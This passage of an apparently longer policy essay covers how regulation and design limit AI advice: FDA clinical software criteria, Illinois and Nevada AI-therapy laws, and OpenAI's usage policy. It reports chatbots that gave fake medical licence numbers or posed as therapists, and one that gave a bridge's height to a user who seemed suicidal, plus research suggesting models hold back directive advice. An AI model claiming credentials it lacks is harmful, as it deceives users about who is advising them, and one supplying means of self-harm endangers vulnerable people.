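The gap is widest where the community agrees most, so he concludes that the models limit how directive their advice gets, however clear the situation is. The figures only partly support this. All four models used more words about leaving on the high-consensus posts, and each model's share stayed at roughly the same fraction of the community's. Choosing posts for their comments about leaving also guarantees a high figure for the community. The models were small and cheap. Reddit's voting system also rewards blunt advice, so the community is not a standard for good advice.

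Another of van Nuenen's tests gives better evidence that permission is a separate speech act. He told the models to answer 500 posts as a member of the community would. The gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, but the gap in permission, measured by phrases such as "you don't have to" as against "you deserve", grew by 77%. The models could therefore recommend leaving more often without becoming more likely to tell people they were free to go, although counting set phrases is a crude way to identify speech acts.

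A report-only assistant would withhold both by design. If the woman wrote to one, it could accurately quote a definition of controlling behavior without helping her. But some permissions already exist, and an assistant can report them. A legal aid organization could approve a sentence such as "The law here does not require you to have your husband's permission to leave", which the assistant could then show her. Leaving a controlling partner can be dangerous, so the assistant could also give her the number of a domestic abuse service, whose staff could ask about her situation and help her plan.

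## Regulation: laws that turn on what software says

Liability usually follows harm, as it did for Air Canada, but regulators can restrict what software says before anyone relies on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same test to all clinical software, including language models. Illinois and Nevada have laws specifically about AI in mental health care. OpenAI's usage policy also binds the companies that build assistants on its models, though it is not a law.

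### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need the FDA's permission to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law.

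The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

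Some software that only displays or prints medical information has its own exemption, and the FDA does not count it as decision support. The third criterion allows decision support software to make recommendations, but not to give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The software can list treatment options, even in order of priority, but it fails the criterion if it gives a single answer.

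The FDA's distinction does not match Searle's classes of speech acts. A definite diagnosis (an assertion) and an order to give a drug (a directive) both fail, while a suggestion to consider one of several drugs passes. The FDA seems to care mainly about how much of the decision the software leaves to the professional.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's sources and methods in plain language. It also wants the output to point out missing or corrupted data, which is a kind of gap report. At the FDA's town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), an official said that software built on a language model may meet this criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. That could be difficult, since the models' quotations in the Johns Hopkins study often supported only part of their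 advice.

### Three outputs about digoxin

Two of the FDA's examples involve digoxin, a heart medicine that can be fatal in overdose. Amiodarone, another heart medicine, can raise digoxin levels in the blood. The table applies the guidance to three invented outputs.

| Output | Shown to a doctor | Shown to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The interactions section of the approved label, copied word for word | Not a device, if the doctor can see the source and its date | Unclear, but probably not a recommendation |
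| "This patient takes digoxin and amiodarone. Amiodarone can raise digoxin levels." | Not a device, if the warning has a sound, current source and the doctor has time to check it | Probably a device |
| "Stop digoxin." | A device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if no other option is appropriate | A device |

The second column follows the guidance fairly closely. The FDA lists interaction warnings and a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin among the functions that can qualify for the exemption. Software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote remains a device, because it gives a specific answer to an urgent question.

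The last column involves more guesswork. The FDA treats an interaction warning to a doctor as a form of recommendation, so the same warning to a patient is presumably one too. Label text is harder to classify because labels contain instructions as well as facts.

A developer could replace "Stop digoxin" with "Options to consider: stop digoxin, lower the dose, or measure the digoxin level first." That would probably meet the third criterion, even with stopping listed first. The longer version leaves the doctor more room to decide, but a tired doctor may take the first option. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says it gets worse when people must act urgently. If the patient might die within the hour, the software would be regulated under either wording, because the doctor would have no time to review the basis for its suggestion.

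### What changed in January 2026

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. The four criteria, which come from the statute, did not change.

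Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion. The most important change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

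Without this policy, a developer whose software found only one sensible treatment would have a reason to add a second that no doctor should choose. Because the padded list would be less honest than the single recommendation, the revision removes one incentive for evasive wording. But the guidance explains "clinically appropriate" only through examples, and the developer has to make the initial judgement about whether a second option exists.

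The FDA also stopped considering urgency under the third criterion, but still considers it under the fourth. The new policy can benefit software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. At the town hall, the FDA official explained that the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis for a 24-hour prediction. The official added that some of these predictions might still pass, but did not say which.

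A program that detected sepsis from Mrs Hale's record and alerted the doctor would still be a device, even though Priya can phone the doctor with the same conclusion. The FDA does not forbid such an alert, but it can require the maker to show that the program is safe and effective. That seems reasonable for a warning that a doctor has no time to check.

Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

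### Software addressed to patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers, such as a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, is therefore a device.

The immediate reason is the statute's wording, but the fourth criterion suggests a rationale. The exemption depends on a reader who can check the software's reasoning, and the FDA's examples assume professionals with enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind it. The evidence on test results suggests that few patients could do this.

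The FDA does not review all software classified as a device. Under separate policies, it leaves some lower-risk software alone, including some intended for patients. Still, a developer can often avoid the question of review by selling to doctors instead, and people without a doctor then get no benefit from the software.

### Illinois and the therapist's assistant

In August 2025, the Illinois department that licenses professionals announced a law on AI in therapy that state legislators had passed unanimously (IDFPR, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Nobody may offer such services to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts them.

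Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing, and drafting messages about practical arrangements. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data, and finding outside resources or referrals for clients. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give specific consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as specific consent.

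A professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved. AI also may not engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. The term covers any interaction in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern, and the act's examples include guidance, emotional support, reassurance and empathy.

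Here is how the act would probably apply to a therapist's assistant that writes to clients.

| Message to the client | Speech act | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your next session is on Tuesday at three." | Report | Yes |
| "These two support groups meet near you." | Referral | Probably |
| "That sounds very painful." | Expressive | No |
| "You seem depressed today." | Inference | No |
| "Try writing down your worries before bed." | Directive | No, but AI may draft it for the therapist to approve and give |

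The result is close to a report-only assistant, except that the act also restricts expressives. In Illinois, a therapist's use of an AI assistant that consoles clients may be illegal, whereas Alaska's court removed condolences from its probate assistant by choice.

The definition of administrative support is unclear. It covers only tasks that "do not involve communication", yet its examples include appointment reminders. The legislators presumably meant to exclude only therapeutic communication.

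The ban on detecting mental states could cause a more serious problem. Suppose a client writes to the scheduling assistant, "Cancel all my sessions. I won't be needing them." A good receptionist would tell the therapist immediately. But a program that flagged the message because the client sounded suicidal would be detecting a mental state, and the act has no exception for emergencies. A safer design would forward every cancellation to the therapist and include a crisis number in every confirmation, so the program would not have to infer anything about the client.

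Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000 after a hearing. IDFPR relies on complaints to find violations, according to the Daily Herald. There seems to be no published fine or order under the act yet. Companies may be complying, or nobody may have complained about those that aren't.

Nevada's law took effect earlier, on 1 July 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits a company from stating or implying that its AI can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist. A company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it, which probably excludes a general chatbot that happens to comfort someone. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Nevada is stricter than Illinois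 with licensed professionals, allowing them to use AI only for administrative tasks and requiring them to check the accuracy of session notes and data it produces. Both states exempt self-help materials that do not purport to offer professional care.

By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had also banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill whose author wanted to let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

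### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

In autumn 2025, a false rumour spread that ChatGPT had stopped answering medical and legal questions. OpenAI had published a new version of its usage policy on 29 October, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on legal advice. ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, wrote on 3 November that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*.

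People had confused a rule about how customers may use the model with a rule about what the model may write. Clio's *OpenAI’s Usage Policies Update and the Case for Legal-Specific AI* quotes an earlier version of the usage rule that already prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified professional's review.

OpenAI has since changed the wording again. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose access to OpenAI's services.

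The October 2025 version prohibited using the services for the "provision" of such advice, so a tenant who asked ChatGPT how to fight her own eviction could have worried that she was violating it. The new version covers tools that advise other people. It seems to allow her question, but a company that sells an eviction-advice tool must involve a lawyer.

The policy does not specify how much involvement by a lawyer is "appropriate". A lawyer might read every answer, approve a stock of sentences in advance, or check a sample each month. "Tailored" is also hard to define, for much the same reason that court guides disagree about legal advice. "Tenants can ask the court for more time" is general information, but it becomes something like advice when it answers a question from a tenant with a hearing tomorrow.

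A report-only assistant should usually comply without involving a professional, because it gives no advice. But the clause would not prevent the most dangerous answer in the café, because nobody needs a licence to call the pesto safe, even though saying so could kill the boy. Licensing rules follow the boundaries of professions, which only roughly match the risks of a wrong answer.

### Fake credentials and the Brooklyn Bridge

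Supporters of such limits can point to chatbots that claimed qualifications they did not have. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that a reporter then tested other companion and role-playing chatbots and found bots on five more sites that gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. The Consumer Federation of America had already complained to regulators in all 50 states about chatbots that posed as licensed therapists and falsely promised confidentiality.

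A ban on claiming credentials is relatively easy to enforce, because an investigator can ask the chatbot for its licence number and look it up. This supports Nevada's ban on false representations and the similar clause in OpenAI's policy. It is a much weaker reason for banning reassurance or empathy from a program that claims no credentials.

Some replies are dangerous even though they contain no advice. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* describes a therapy chatbot's answer to a user who had lost a job and seemed to be looking for a tall bridge. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Giving the height was a report, so an assistant restricted to reports could have done the same if it had access to a database of bridges. To withhold the height, it would have needed to detect the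 user's state of mind.

Illinois could penalise the company for offering that chatbot as therapy, regardless of what it said about bridges. This is an advantage of regulating the service as well as what the chatbot says. Such regulation would help less if the company called the same chatbot a companion.

Critics worry that companies will just relabel their products. In *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*, the law firm Baker Botts advises developers not to market products as "therapy" unless a licensed professional will supervise their use. The advice is sensible, but a developer could follow it by changing only the advertisement. The Daily Herald asks whether a website disclaimer would be enough. Mario Treto Jr., who heads IDFPR, would not discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law". The act's definition covers services meant to improve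 mental health, whatever they are called, so a new label might not work. Until someone tests the definition, a developer of a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises cannot be sure whether the product is therapy or exempt self-help.

### What the limits cost

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* criticizes both laws for treating a carefully tested system much like an untested one. The FDA's approach is better in this respect, because a maker with good evidence can apply for permission. Under the Illinois act, a company could not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, however strong its evidence.

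The act's supporters have also given critics a reason to question the motives behind it. IDFPR said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of thousands of mental health providers, but protecting those jobs doesn't help people who can't afford to see a provider.

At least one AI therapy provider, Ash, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules, according to Particle News' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. If those users turned to a general chatbot instead, the law may have moved them away from a product designed for mental health. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, or what happened to them. The lawyer Oliver Roberts similarly told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's policy would hurt people without lawyers, who would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice. The policy's 2026 wording should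 reduce that danger, since it is aimed at those who build tools for others.

These arguments show that bans do harm only if the advice people lose would have helped them. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that, but it tested older models on physical symptoms, so it is weak evidence about therapy in 2026. Seven states now have bans, and researchers could compare them with the other states. Before and after each ban, they could track how often people use chatbots for distress, how long people wait for a therapist, and how many arrive at emergency departments in a crisis.

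In the meantime, a state can at least make the referral useful. Nevada's law requires officials to publish information about free or low-cost services for people in a mental health crisis. An assistant that isn't allowed to counsel someone could still show them this information, with phone numbers and opening hours, if somebody keeps it up to date.
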